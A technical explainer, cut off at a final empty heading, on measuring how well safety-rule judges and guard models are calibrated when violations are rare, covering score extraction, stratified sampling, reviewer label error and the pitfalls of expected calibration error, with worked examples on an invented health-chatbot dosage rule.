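# Measuring the calibration of safety-rule judges when violations are rare

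## What a safety-rule judge reports and what calibration requires

A safety-rule judge is a language model or trained classifier that reads an AI system's output and scores how likely the output is to break a written rule. Companies that run chatbots use judges to block harmful replies before users see them, choose replies for human review, and estimate how often a system breaks its rules. Some judges are general-purpose language models with the rule written into the prompt. Others, known as guard models, have had extra training on labelled examples of safe and unsafe text. *Llama Guard* (2023) introduced an early guard model that takes its list of forbidden categories in the prompt.

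A judge is calibrated if its scores match how often outputs break the rule, so that 30% of the outputs it scores 0.3 are violations. Checking this is fairly routine when violations are common. It is harder when only one output in several hundred or several thousand is a violation, because almost all the data then comes from compliant outputs.

Suppose a rule forbids a health chatbot from telling an individual user what dose of a prescription medicine to take. The reply "At your weight, take 40 mg of propranolol twice a day" breaks the rule. The reply "Propranolol doses differ between patients, so ask a pharmacist or whoever prescribed it" complies, although it also names the drug and talks about doses. Human reviewers working from written guidelines give each output a reference label. An output labeled as breaking the rule is a violation, and every other output is compliant.

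The judge scores each output without access to its label. It might give the first reply a score of 0.97 and the second 0.04. Each score is the judge's stated probability that the output is a violation. The operator picks a threshold, say 0.5, and the judge flags every output that scores at or above it.

### Reading a score from a language model

A language model asked for a verdict normally returns a word without a score. For example, *Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing* (2025) prompted OpenAI's GPT models with the policy and the text to judge, and allowed only "Safe" or "Unsafe" as an answer.

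The score lies one step further back. A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words), and before each one it computes a number, called a logit, for every token it could write next. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, took the logits of the two verdict tokens and normalised them. With u for the logit of "unsafe" and s for the logit of "safe":

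score = exp(u) / (exp(u) + exp(s))

The score ignores any probability the model put on tokens other than "safe" and "unsafe". If the model gives "safe" 0.72, "unsafe" 0.08 and all other tokens together 0.20, the score is 0.08 / (0.72 + 0.08) = 0.10. The same formula applies to guard models that use different verdict words, such as "yes" and "no".

The alternative is to ask the model for a number. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) tried this by adding a 0–100 confidence field to the judge's answer. Operators often have little choice. *VERDI* reports that, as of March 2026, Anthropic provided no token probabilities for any Claude model, and OpenAI's reasoning models did not return them when reasoning was on. Even when token probabilities are available, they may carry almost no information. When GPT-4.1-mini answered in JSON, the usual format for automated evaluation, at least 99.4% of the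 probabilities were above 0.999. Such a judge in effect gives only two scores, one near 0 and one near 1. The judges in *VERDI* checked factual claims, not safety rules, but there is no obvious reason to expect more informative probabilities from JSON answers about a dosage rule.

Stated numbers tend instead to be too high. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) compared them with two other signals: the share of ten repeated runs that reach the same verdict, and a probe (a small linear model fitted to the judge's internal activations). The probe was better calibrated on most of the test sets, but it needs access to the model's internals, which commercial services don't give. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that, within one model, either token probabilities or stated numbers can be well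 calibrated while the other is not, so a calibration result means little until the evaluator names the signal.

### Score and confidence

Much of this literature measures the calibration of confidence, which is easily confused with the score. Confidence is the larger of the score and one minus the score. With a threshold of 0.5, it is the probability the judge gives to its own verdict. Confidence is 0.96 both for a "compliant" verdict with score 0.04 and for a "violation" verdict with score 0.96. Recovering the score from a model's stated confidence therefore also requires its verdict.

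The difference between calibration on confidence and calibration on scores matters a lot when violations are rare. Suppose a judge scores 1,000 outputs at 0.02, of which 20 are violations, and ten outputs at 0.98, of which five are violations. All 1,010 verdicts have confidence 0.98. The judge is right on 980 of the first group and five of the second, or 97.5% overall, so its confidence looks almost perfectly calibrated even though half of its flags are wrong. Liu and colleagues define calibration on confidence, as most work on classifiers does. Defining it on scores is more useful for a safety rule because it separates suspected violations from outputs the judge passes.

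### Calibration, discrimination and prevalence

Written out, a judge is calibrated if, for every score p that it gives,

P(violation | score = p) = p

Calibration describes groups of outputs, so a calibrated judge need not identify which member of a group is the violation. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of a model that always reports confidence 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help find the wrong answers. Similarly, a judge that scores every reply 0.02 is calibrated if 2% of the replies are violations.

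Such a judge lacks discrimination, which is how well the scores rank violations above compliant outputs, regardless of their numerical values. Suppose a second judge scores ten replies, giving 0.9 to the two violations and 0.6 to the eight compliant replies. Both violations rank above every compliant reply, so its discrimination is perfect, but its calibration is bad because none of the replies scored 0.6 is a violation. Subtracting 0.5 from every score would leave the ranking unchanged.

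Actual guard models show a milder version of this. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared their guard model, LLaDA-Guard, with Qwen3Guard and others. Qwen3Guard ranked unsafe text best, scoring 94.06 out of 100 on a standard ranking measure against 92.66 for LLaDA-Guard. But its expected calibration error (ECE), the usual one-number summary of the gap between stated and observed frequencies, was 0.138, against 0.088 for LLaDA-Guard. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 frontier models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

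The third quantity, prevalence (π), is the share of outputs in a population that are violations. Calibration depends on prevalence, so a judge can be calibrated on one population and not on another. Radharapu and colleagues found a similar effect with the open model GPT-OSS-20B. The ECE of its stated confidence was 0.22 on one set of human preference judgments and 0.02 on RewardBench, an easier benchmark. They attribute the good RewardBench results of stated confidence to the judges' accuracy there, which was high enough to match their inflated confidence. Rare violations create the same conditions, because a judge that passes every output is right nearly all the time.

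### Decisions that use the score as a number

Some uses of a judge depend on the scores themselves, while others require only the ranking. For example, if reviewers read the 200 highest-scoring replies each day, it doesn't matter whether the top one scored 0.9 or 0.3.

Deciding whether to block a reply requires a calibrated score. Suppose an operator considers one violation that reaches a user to be as bad as 19 compliant replies wrongly blocked. Passing a reply with score p then has an expected loss of 19p, and blocking it has an expected loss of 1 − p. Blocking is better when 19p exceeds 1 − p, which means p is above 0.05. This threshold is right only if p matches how often replies with that score are violations. If only one in 500 replies scored just above 0.05 is a violation, the operator blocks 499 compliant replies for each violation caught in that range, although it was willing to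 block only 19.

Systems often use thresholds to decide which cases to send to review, too. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) describes a filter for Bangla prompts that refuses a prompt when its unsafe score reaches 0.43. The filter sends any other prompt to review if its uncertainty, defined as one minus the probability of the most likely class, reaches 0.45, and allows the rest. The developers chose both thresholds on a labelled development set of 348 prompts. Such tuning can make up for poor calibration, because a threshold chosen on labelled data does not have to be meaningful as a probability. But it requires enough labelled violations, and the tuned thresholds may stop working when the traffic changes.

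A judge that ranks replies correctly can still miscount violations. If its scores are calibrated, their sum is the expected number of violations, so 10,000 replies each scored 0.02 should contain about 200. If its scores are all three times too high, the count is also three times too high, and checking the ranking would not reveal the error.

### How rare violations are in real traffic

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.05% contained indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.03% suggested heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The corresponding shares of weekly users were 0.07%, 0.15% and 0.15%. OpenAI cautioned that because these events are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers significantly.

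These are rates of sensitive conversations, and a violation also requires a bad reply. If 0.05% of messages raise the subject of suicide and the model mishandles one in ten of them (an invented figure), the prevalence of violations is 0.005%, or five in 100,000.

Other topics are far more common. *WildChat* (2024), a collection of about a million user conversations with ChatGPT through a free public interface, reports the share of text that OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged in each category: 0.05% for self-harm, 0.14% for hate, 0.70% for harassment, 0.79% for violence and 5.93% for sexual content. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) used all of these rates except harassment as estimates of prevalence and argued that benchmark failure rates should be weighted by them. The rate for sexual content is more than a hundred times the rate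 for self-harm, so a chatbot's "violation rate" means little unless the rule is specified.

The WildChat numbers come from classifiers, not human labels, and classifiers disagree. OpenAI's tool flagged 5.18% of the chatbot's turns and a second classifier, Detoxify, flagged 3.91%, but only 2.50% of turns got a flag from both. In *ShareChat* (2025), a newer collection from five chatbots, the same two tools flagged 3.2% and 1.6% of model turns. Selection affects both collections, probably in opposite directions. WildChat let people chat anonymously, which may have attracted more toxic use, while ShareChat contains only conversations that users chose to share.

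Human labels exist for a smaller sample. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) started from 21,012 distinct prompts that users had sent to a Taiwanese assistant. Automated filters picked out 930, and annotators judged 48 of those unsafe. Those 48 are 0.23% of the original prompts, which is a lower bound on the unsafe share because nobody labelled the prompts the filters left out. The finished data set, which also includes forum posts and machine-written unsafe prompts, was 7.18% unsafe. Testing a judge on the finished set would therefore expose it to unsafe prompts about 30 times as often as annotators found them in the original traffic.

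### The example data

All the calculations use one invented data set. The health chatbot has produced 100,000 replies, and reviewers have checked every one against the dosage rule, which is more than a real team could label. They found 500 violations, so π = 0.5%. This rate is higher than OpenAI's figures and lower than several of WildChat's. Judge A gives each reply one of four scores.

| Score from judge A | Outputs | Violations | Compliant outputs |
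|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.001 | 98,000 | 98 | 97,902 |
| 0.10 | 1,000 | 52 | 948 |
| 0.60 | 500 | 100 | 400 |
| 0.95 | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| Total | 100,000 | 500 | 99,500 |

Judge B gives each of the same 100,000 replies a score of 0.005. It is calibrated, because 0.5% of the replies with that score are violations. But it has no discrimination, so an operator looking for the 500 violations would do as well by picking replies at random.

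## Collecting and labelling a test sample

A team that has 100,000 replies but can label only 2,000 has to estimate the judge's calibration from a sample. The obvious approach is to draw the 2,000 at random, which gives each reply a 2% chance of selection.

### What a random sample gives

On average, a random sample of 2,000 replies from the example data contains 1,960 scored 0.001 but only 20 scored 0.10, 10 scored 0.60 and 10 scored 0.95. About ten of the 2,000 are violations. If five of the ten replies scored 0.95 are violations, the natural estimate is that half of all replies with that score break the rule, but ten labels are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

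If five of ten labelled items with a score of 0.95 are violations, the 95% exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval for the violation rate runs from 19% to 81%. The lower limit is the rate at which ten labels would include five or more violations with probability 2.5%, and the upper limit is the rate at which they would include five or fewer with the same probability. The sample is therefore enough to conclude that 0.95 is too high, but not to tell whether the right score is nearer 0.2 or 0.8.

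Exact intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, but simpler methods can fall well short of that in small groups. In simulations reported in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), bootstrap intervals, which are computed by repeatedly resampling the labels, contained the true rate only 69% of the time with 15 labels, compared with 96% for the Wilson interval, an approximation designed for proportions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals over the textbook interval based on the normal distribution. The textbook interval happens to agree with the exact one for five violations in ten labels, but when no violations are found it shrinks to zero width, as if the true rate were certainly zero.

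Random sampling is also a poor way to estimate recall, the share of violations that the judge flags. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show that with n random labels and true recall R, the variance of the estimate is approximately

R(1 − R) / (nπ)

so halving the prevalence doubles the number of labels needed. If the operator flags every reply scored 0.10 or higher, judge A catches 402 of the 500 violations, a recall of 80%. With 2,000 random labels the standard error of the estimate is about 13 percentage points. Reducing it to five points would take about 12,600 labels.

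### Sampling by score group

The judge can score every reply, so the team can use the scores to decide which replies to label. This form of stratified sampling has four steps.

1. Divide all the replies into groups by score.
2. Choose a number of labels for each group, with a higher sampling rate where scores are high, and draw that many replies at random within the group.
3. Record each reply's sampling probability, which is the number of labels in its group divided by the number of replies in it.
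4. Weight each label by the inverse of that probability.

Let y be 1 for a violation and 0 for a compliant reply, let q be the sampling probability, and let N be the number of replies in the whole population. The estimated prevalence is

(1/N) × Σ yᵢ/qᵢ

where the sum runs over the labelled replies. Suppose the team takes 500 labels from each of judge A's four groups and gets the following result.

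| Score | Replies | Labels | Weight | Violations found | Weighted violations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.001 | 98,000 | 500 | 196 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 1,000 | 500 | 2 | 26 | 52 |
| 0.60 | 500 | 500 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 500 | 500 | 1 | 250 | 250 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,000 | | 376 | 402 |

The estimated prevalence is 402 / 100,000, or 0.40%. Without weights, it would be 376 / 2,000, or 18.8%. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), a test set for money-laundering detection, gives a real example of the same gap. It keeps every illicit transaction and samples two legitimate ones for each. A detector that flags everything has a precision (the share of flags that are correct) of 33.3% on the reduced set, but 0.123% on the full data. Inverse-probability weights recover the full-data precision.

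The same weights work for any average over replies, including the calibration measures in later sections. They cancel within a single group. *Dear Algo* (2026) describes an audit that oversampled the rarer verdicts of a production judge. The judge's developers needed no weights to estimate how often people agreed with the verdict "relevant", because every record with that verdict had the same chance of selection.

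Evaluators can choose the sample using the scores under test without circularity, because the scores only define the groups, and the labels determine the violation rate in each one. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about sampling by a model's stated confidence. Badly calibrated confidence still gives valid estimates, and it makes them more precise as long as it separates groups with different error rates.

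### Dividing the labelling budget

The best division depends on what the team wants to estimate. For the overall prevalence, the variance of the stratified estimate is

Σ (Nⱼ/N)² × (1 − nⱼ/Nⱼ) × Sⱼ²/nⱼ

where group j has Nⱼ replies and nⱼ labels, and Sⱼ² is the variance of its labels, roughly the violation rate times one minus that rate. Neyman allocation minimises this variance, apart from rounding and the limits set by group size, by making nⱼ proportional to Nⱼ × Sⱼ. Large groups and groups with mixed labels therefore get more. For judge A, three ways of dividing 2,000 labels compare as follows.

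| | Proportional | Equal | Neyman |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Labels at score 0.001 | 1,960 | 500 | 1,643 |
| Labels at score 0.10 | 20 | 500 | 118 |
| Labels at score 0.60 | 10 | 500 | 106 |
| Labels at score 0.95 | 10 | 500 | 133 |
| Standard error of prevalence, in percentage points | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 95% interval at score 0.95, if half are violations | 19–81% | all labelled | about 41–59% |

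Plain random sampling has a standard error of 0.16 points, so equal allocation barely improves the estimate of prevalence, even though it yields far more violations. Almost all the remaining error comes from the low-score group. Choi and colleagues found that equal allocation did even worse on a different task, estimating the accuracy of GPT-5.5 on 8,000 multiple-choice questions. With 200 labels, the typical error was 4.56 percentage points under equal allocation, 2.46 under proportional allocation and 2.41 under Neyman allocation. Most of the model's answers fell in one or two confidence groups, and equal allocation assigned too few labels to those groups.

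Measuring calibration is a different goal, because it requires a reliable estimate of the violation rate at every score. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) spread its expert labels evenly over the judge's score levels for this reason. For judge A, the Neyman allocation seems a reasonable compromise, since over a hundred labels in each upper group are enough to reveal a large error in the scores.

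Neyman allocation depends on the violation rates, which nobody knows in advance. Choi and colleagues estimate them from a pilot of ten labels per group and divide the remaining labels accordingly. They add half a success and half a failure to each pilot count so that a group with no errors found doesn't appear to have zero variance. A pilot this small is misleading when violations are rare. Ten labels from judge A's low-score group would almost certainly contain no violation, and the adjustment would then put the rate at 4.5% when it is really 0.1%. About 97% of the remaining labels would go to that group, compared with 82% if the true rates were used. A larger pilot in that group, or a guess based on earlier audits, would work better.

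Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider a design that uses the judge's verdicts for the count and human labels only to measure the judge's error rates. They also start with a pilot of about ten labels from each true class, then divide the remaining labels between the classes. At a prevalence of 0.5%, however, finding ten violations by random sampling takes about 2,000 labels, so the pilot alone would use up the budget.

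If the team uses some labels to choose a threshold or fit a correction to the scores, it needs other labels to test the result independently. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, use separate sets of human labels to choose judges, fit the calibration, pick the final configuration and run the final test. Splitting labels this way is feasible with a few hundred violations, but not with only ten.

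### Adapting the sampling to finer scores

Most judges give many different scores, so a team can vary the sampling probability continuously. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe such a system at Pinterest. It samples each item in proportion to

views × (score^γ + ε)

where γ controls how strongly the sampling favours high scores, and the small constant ε ensures that every item has some chance of selection. With γ = 1, the system found between 6 and 11 times as many violations per label as sampling by views alone in three policy areas.

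Favouring high scores too strongly makes the estimate less precise. Dobi and colleagues simulated 300,000 items with a violation rate of 0.5% and drew 10,000 of them. Raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the 95% interval by 46%, and raising it to 2 narrowed the interval by about another 15%. At γ = 4, a fifth of the sample were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1 because a few low-score items with very large weights dominated every estimate.

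Marchant and Rubinstein tested a method that updates the sampling as labels come in. They used seven data sets, one of which was for matching product listings and had 1,075 non-matching pairs for every match. On that set, random sampling and proportional stratified sampling both had a mean squared error at least ten times that of methods that favoured likely matches. The two simpler designs were competitive only where the imbalance was milder. This fits the example data, where proportional allocation is only slightly better than random sampling.

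*Low-Shot Validation* (Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues, 2021) estimates F1, a combination of precision and recall, for image classifiers of rare categories. Its method alternates between recalibrating the classifier's scores on the labels collected so far and using the new scores to choose the next batch to label. It needed up to ten times fewer labels than competing methods. With about 100 labels, its F1 estimates had a standard deviation of about 0.07. With random sampling, the standard deviation was still 0.055 after 50,000 labels.

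Part of this efficiency comes from sampling rare categories only from the highest-scoring images, in a range that widens with each batch. Poms and colleagues acknowledge that this can undersample the images that the classifier missed, and accept a slight bias in return for lower variance. A safety team should probably avoid this shortcut, because the missed cases may be the ones that matter most.

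Simple sampling designs can achieve a good part of the gain. In a simulation, *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested a language-model classifier on 60 cases from each of ten probability bands. Compared with random sampling, this reduced the spread of the recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014 and that of the precision estimates from 0.045 to 0.036.

### Violations among the low scores

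All these designs leave the large low-score group as the weak point. In the worked example, 500 labels there found no violation. The one-sided 95% upper limit on the violation rate r solves

(1 − r)^500 = 0.05

which gives r ≈ 0.6%. This sounds small, but 0.6% of 98,000 replies is about 585 violations. Taking the 402 violations in the other groups as known, recall at a threshold of 0.10 could be anywhere from 402/987, or 41%, to 100%.

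The group contains 98 violations, and a sample of 500 would miss all of them about 61% of the time, giving an estimated recall of 100%. One violation in the sample would count as 196 in the group and lower the estimate to 67%, and two would lower it to 51%. The true recall is 80%, but a sample of this size cannot produce that estimate.

Averaged over repeated samples, the estimate is about 85%, so it is also biased upwards. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, found the same bias in document search. In one of his scenarios, true recall was 25%, but the average estimate from 100 labels on each side of the cut-off was 31%. He also points out a perverse incentive, since people who evaluate their own search can raise its apparent recall by labelling fewer of the documents it left out.

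Labelling more items reduces uncertainty slowly. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that ruling out m missed items among N₀ excluded ones takes on the order of N₀/m labels, even if the auditor adapts the sampling along the way and can label every included item. To show with 95% confidence that judge A's low-score group holds fewer than 100 violations, a team would need to label about 2,900 items from the group and find no violations, but a sample of that size would usually contain about three. If the team instead labels 5,000 items from the group and finds five violations, the two-sided 95% interval for recall runs from 64% to 93%.

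Shrinking the group is often better. Suppose a text search shows that only 9,000 of the 98,000 low-score replies mention a quantity of medicine, so the other 89,000 cannot break the dosage rule. If the team labels 500 of the 9,000 and finds no violations, the upper limit on missed violations is about 54, and recall is at least 88%. This only works if the search is reliable. "Double what you take now" gives a dose without a number or a drug name, so the team would still have to sample the replies that the search ruled out.

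When violations are very rare, a team may be able to report only an upper limit on their prevalence. Torabi, Arora and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks*, describe policies at Facebook with between one and ten violations per 100,000 items. On many days their reviewers found none, even with sampling aimed at likely violations, so the team published the upper end of the interval. The lower end is uninformative in such cases, because the exact interval starts at zero whenever the sample contains no harmful output (*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, 2026).

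### Labelling only flagged outputs

In the example, 2,000 replies score 0.10 or higher, so a team that can label 2,000 replies could label only these. It would find 402 violations, more than any other design could, and would learn the true violation rate in the three upper groups. This design is ideal for measuring precision, but the measured recall would be 402 out of 402, or 100%, however many violations the judge had missed.

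No statistical adjustment can correct for labelling only flagged replies, because the unflagged replies had no chance of selection and so have no weight. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that labels from the selected items alone cannot put any useful limit on what the selection missed. In experiments by Poms and colleagues, labelling only the top-scoring images consistently overestimated F1 when labels were few. The fault is easy to spot in a data set because there are no labels below the threshold and measured recall is exactly 100%. It is harder to spot when a different judge fills the review queue that supplies the labels, because the queue can include some replies that the tested judge scored low while still leaving out most of the traffic.

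### Wrong labels on compliant outputs

Reviewers make mistakes, and when violations are rare, mistakes on compliant outputs do most of the damage. If reviewers recognise a share r of true violations and wrongly mark a share f of compliant outputs as violations, then

apparent prevalence = rπ + f(1 − π)

With π = 0.5%, r = 1 and f = 0.5%, the apparent prevalence is almost 1.0%, twice the true value. Missing 10% of violations has a much smaller effect. With r = 0.9 and f = 0, the apparent prevalence is 0.45%. Dobi and colleagues calculate that about half of apparent violations are false when the prevalence and the false-positive rate are both 0.1%.

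These mistakes also make the judge look worse than it is, because most of them fall in the low-score group, which holds most of the compliant replies. If reviewers labelled the whole example data set with f = 0.5%, they would add about 490 false violations to the 98 real ones in that group. A correct score of 0.001 would look six times too low, and apparent recall would fall from 80% to 41%. In the stratified sample, each false violation in that group adds 196 violations to the estimate.

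Human reviewers can have error rates above 0.5%. Dobi and colleagues compared single reviews by trained non-experts with a majority vote of three. The vote lowered the false-positive rate by 1.9 percentage points in one policy area and 1.3 in another, so the single reviewers' rates must have been at least that high. Test sets of this kind may contain harder cases than ordinary traffic, where the rate could well be lower.

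The formula (apparent prevalence − f) / (r − f) can in principle remove the bias, but it requires a precise value of f. Suppose experts recheck 1,000 compliant replies and find that reviewers wrongly marked five of them. The exact interval for f is 0.16% to 1.16%, so the corrected prevalence could be anywhere from zero to 0.84%. Choi and colleagues add that if nobody knows how reliable the reviewers are, one label per output is generally not enough to identify the true rate.

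Rechecking the labels with the largest weights is more practical. At Pinterest, experts recheck the apparent violations that most influence an unusual estimate. For judge A, these would be the few violations found in the low-score group. If most turn out to be compliant, label error is a serious problem throughout the sample. The team should also recheck some replies labelled compliant, because correcting mistakes in only one direction introduces bias. Reviewers shouldn't see the judge's score, which might sway them. The experts in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* saw neither the judge's label nor the model's name.

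### Synthetic and blatant violations

Violations written for the test can make a judge's recall look higher than it is on natural ones. Suppose a developer with few natural violations asks a language model for 500 replies that plainly state a dose, and judge A scores 490 of them 0.95. Recall would appear to be at least 98%. Among the natural violations, however, only half score 0.95 and about a fifth score 0.001. The scores differ because the generated replies resemble "take 40 mg twice a day" much more than "double what you take now".

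Choosing only clear-cut violations from real traffic has the same effect. In *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026) dropped borderline cases from a synthetic set of severe failures, and they describe their results as "not a population recall estimate".

Inverse-probability weights can't correct for synthetic replies, which were never part of the traffic and so have no sampling probability. Adjusting the scores for prevalence can correct for having too many violations in the test set, but the synthetic violations may still differ in kind from natural ones. If the synthetic violations' scores cluster near 1 while those of natural violations found by sampling spread across the range, the synthetic set is too easy. The team can still use the set to check that a new version of the judge catches severe cases, as long as it keeps the set out of the estimates.

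## Why expected calibration error can look good for a poor judge

To compute expected calibration error (ECE), a team sorts the outputs into bins by score and compares the average score in each bin with the share of violations there. It then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the outputs:

ECE = Σ (nⱼ/N) × |vⱼ − pⱼ|

Bin j holds nⱼ of the N outputs, pⱼ is their average score, and vⱼ is the share that are violations. A calibrated judge has an ECE of 0, and the worst possible value is 1. For judge A, with one bin per score, the calculation is as follows.

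| Score | Outputs | Share that are violations | Gap | Gap × outputs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.001 | 98,000 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 1,000 | 0.052 | 0.048 | 48 |
| 0.60 | 500 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 200 |
| 0.95 | 500 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 225 |
| Total | 100,000 | | | 473 |

Judge A's ECE is 473 / 100,000, or 0.0047, so its scores differ from the observed frequencies by less than half a percentage point on average. This looks excellent even though only half of the replies it scores 0.95 are violations, and only a fifth of those it scores 0.60.

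Judge B gives every reply a score of 0.005 and has a perfect ECE of 0, even though it cannot distinguish violations from other replies. Even a judge that scored every reply 0, and so never flagged anything, would have an ECE of 0.005 on the example data, hardly worse than judge A's.

### How much a few outputs can add

No gap can be larger than 1, so a range of scores that holds a share w of the replies can add at most w to ECE. Judge A gives scores of 0.60 or higher to 1% of replies. If all of those replies were compliant, all of its flags at a threshold of 0.5 would be wrong, and ECE would be (0 + 48 + 300 + 475) / 100,000, or 0.0082.

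Missed violations have little effect for a different reason. The low-score group holds 98% of the replies, so its weight is large, but there are too few violations to create a large gap. If all 500 violations had a score of 0.001, the gap in that group would add only 0.004 to ECE. More generally, the gap between two positive numbers is never more than their sum, so

ECE ≤ average score + π

Any judge that seldom gives high scores will therefore have a low ECE when violations are rare.

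Matsubara, Tax and colleagues (2023), in *TCE*, show the effect in a simulation. They trained one model on data where 1% of cases were positive and tested it on data with no positive cases. Its predictions were all too high, yet its ECE was 0.0094, lower than the 0.0138 of a well-calibrated model on data with 50% positive cases.

One proposed alternative to the average gap is the percentage of predictions that a binomial test rejects as inconsistent with the labels in their bin. On one imbalanced data set of web pages, five models had ECEs between 0.0043 and 0.0234, but the test rejected between 40% and almost 100% of their predictions. This percentage can also mislead, because with enough labels the test will reject a prediction that is wrong by a trivial amount.

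### Changing the weights

Other measures use the same gaps but give more weight to small bins or large errors. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) lists 82 calibration metrics, including the four alternatives below.

| Measure | How it combines the gaps | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| ECE | Average weighted by bin share | 0.0047 | 0 |
| Root-mean-square calibration error | Square root of the weighted average of squared gaps | 0.043 | 0 |
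| Imbalanced calibration error | Weights closer to equal as the classes become more unequal | 0.21 | 0 |
| Region-balanced ECE | Equal weight for every bin with enough cases | 0.22 | 0 |
| Maximum calibration error | Largest gap in any bin | 0.45 | 0 |

Judge A's result varies almost a hundredfold with the choice of weights. Judge B scores 0 on every row because it is calibrated, so no set of weights can show that it fails to distinguish violations from non-violations.

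The usual weights make the result more stable, which is why *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends them. A random sample of 2,000 provides about ten labels at a score of 0.95, so the measured gap there would usually fall anywhere between 0.15 and 0.75. *Socrates Loss* (2026) leaves out maximum calibration error because sparse bins and rare events can distort it. Region-balanced ECE avoids some of this noise by dropping bins with too few cases, but in a random sample those may be the bins that contain the flags. These alternatives work much better when the team has sampled by score group.

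Lek and colleagues supplement ECE with a different measure, the share of examples that a guard model gets wrong with confidence above 90%. For judge A, these errors are the 98 violations scored 0.001 and the 250 compliant replies scored 0.95. Together they are only 0.35% of all replies, so this rate also looks small when flags are rare. Measures restricted to high scores avoid this problem.

### ECE on confidence

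Many evaluations compute ECE on confidence, the probability that the judge gives to its own verdict. They bin the outputs by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its share of correct verdicts. Both versions are called ECE, and the notation doesn't always distinguish them. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) writes the formula with "acc" and "conf", which normally stand for accuracy and confidence, but defines them as the rate of positive cases and the average predicted probability.

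With a threshold of 0.5, the two versions would agree if every distinct score had its own bin. A score that is 0.1 too high gives a confidence that is 0.1 too high or too low, depending on the verdict, so the size of the error is the same. The versions differ because very low and very high scores both have high confidence, so the confidence version puts them in the same bin.

Suppose an evaluator sorts judge A's verdicts into ten equal-width bins by confidence, with each bin including its upper edge. The verdicts on the 98,000 replies scored 0.001 have confidence 0.999, and those on the 500 replies scored 0.95 have confidence 0.95, so both groups fall in the top bin. The average confidence in that bin is 99.9% and the accuracy is 99.6%, so the bin looks well calibrated even though half of the flags in it are wrong.

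Merging the groups can also make a worse judge look better. If judge A scored the 98,000 low-score replies 0.005, five times too high, its ECE on scores would rise from 0.0047 to 0.0087. Its ECE on confidence would fall from 0.0047 to 0.0042, because its underconfidence in those verdicts would partly offset its overconfidence in the flags. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) warns about this kind of cancellation within a bin.

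Confidence is convenient when a classifier has many classes, but a judge has only two, and its score already describes both. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) calls using the confidence version of expected calibration error on two-class problems "quite unfortunate".

### Where the bins begin and end

ECE can change depending on which edge each bin includes. The 1,000 replies that Judge A scored 0.10 have confidence 0.90, which is the lower edge of the top bin. If bins include their lower edge instead of their upper edge, these replies join the top bin. The judge is slightly underconfident about them, which cancels part of its overconfidence in the flags, and ECE on confidence drops by a fifth, to 0.0038.

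When computed on scores, judge A's ECE is the same for any choice of bins. None of its four scores is too low, so no underestimates offset the overestimates. Even a single bin for all 100,000 replies gives 0.0047, the difference between the average score of 0.0097 and the prevalence of 0.0050. Matsubara and colleagues found a similar result in real data, where ECE did little more than compare the average prediction with the average outcome when most predictions fell in one bin.

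The main alternative to equal-width bins is equal-count bins, which each hold the same number of replies. They avoid nearly empty bins, but they don't separate rare flags from other replies. With ten such bins, judge A's top bin would contain all 2,000 replies scored 0.10 or higher and 8,000 of those scored 0.001. The bin's average score would be 8.8% and its violation rate 4.1%. This gap shows that some scores are too high, but not that only half of the replies scored 0.95 are violations. Putting the 500 highest scores in their own bin would take 200 equal-count bins.

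The choice of bins can also change which model looks best. In another test by Matsubara and colleagues, a random forest had the lowest ECE of five models with equal-width bins (0.0127), but only the third lowest with equal-count bins (0.0177). *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions* points out that an arbitrary choice of bins allows an analyst to "fudge results", deliberately or not, which is a particular concern when a regulator sets a limit. Fixing the bins before seeing the labels would remove most of that freedom.

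### Bias in small samples

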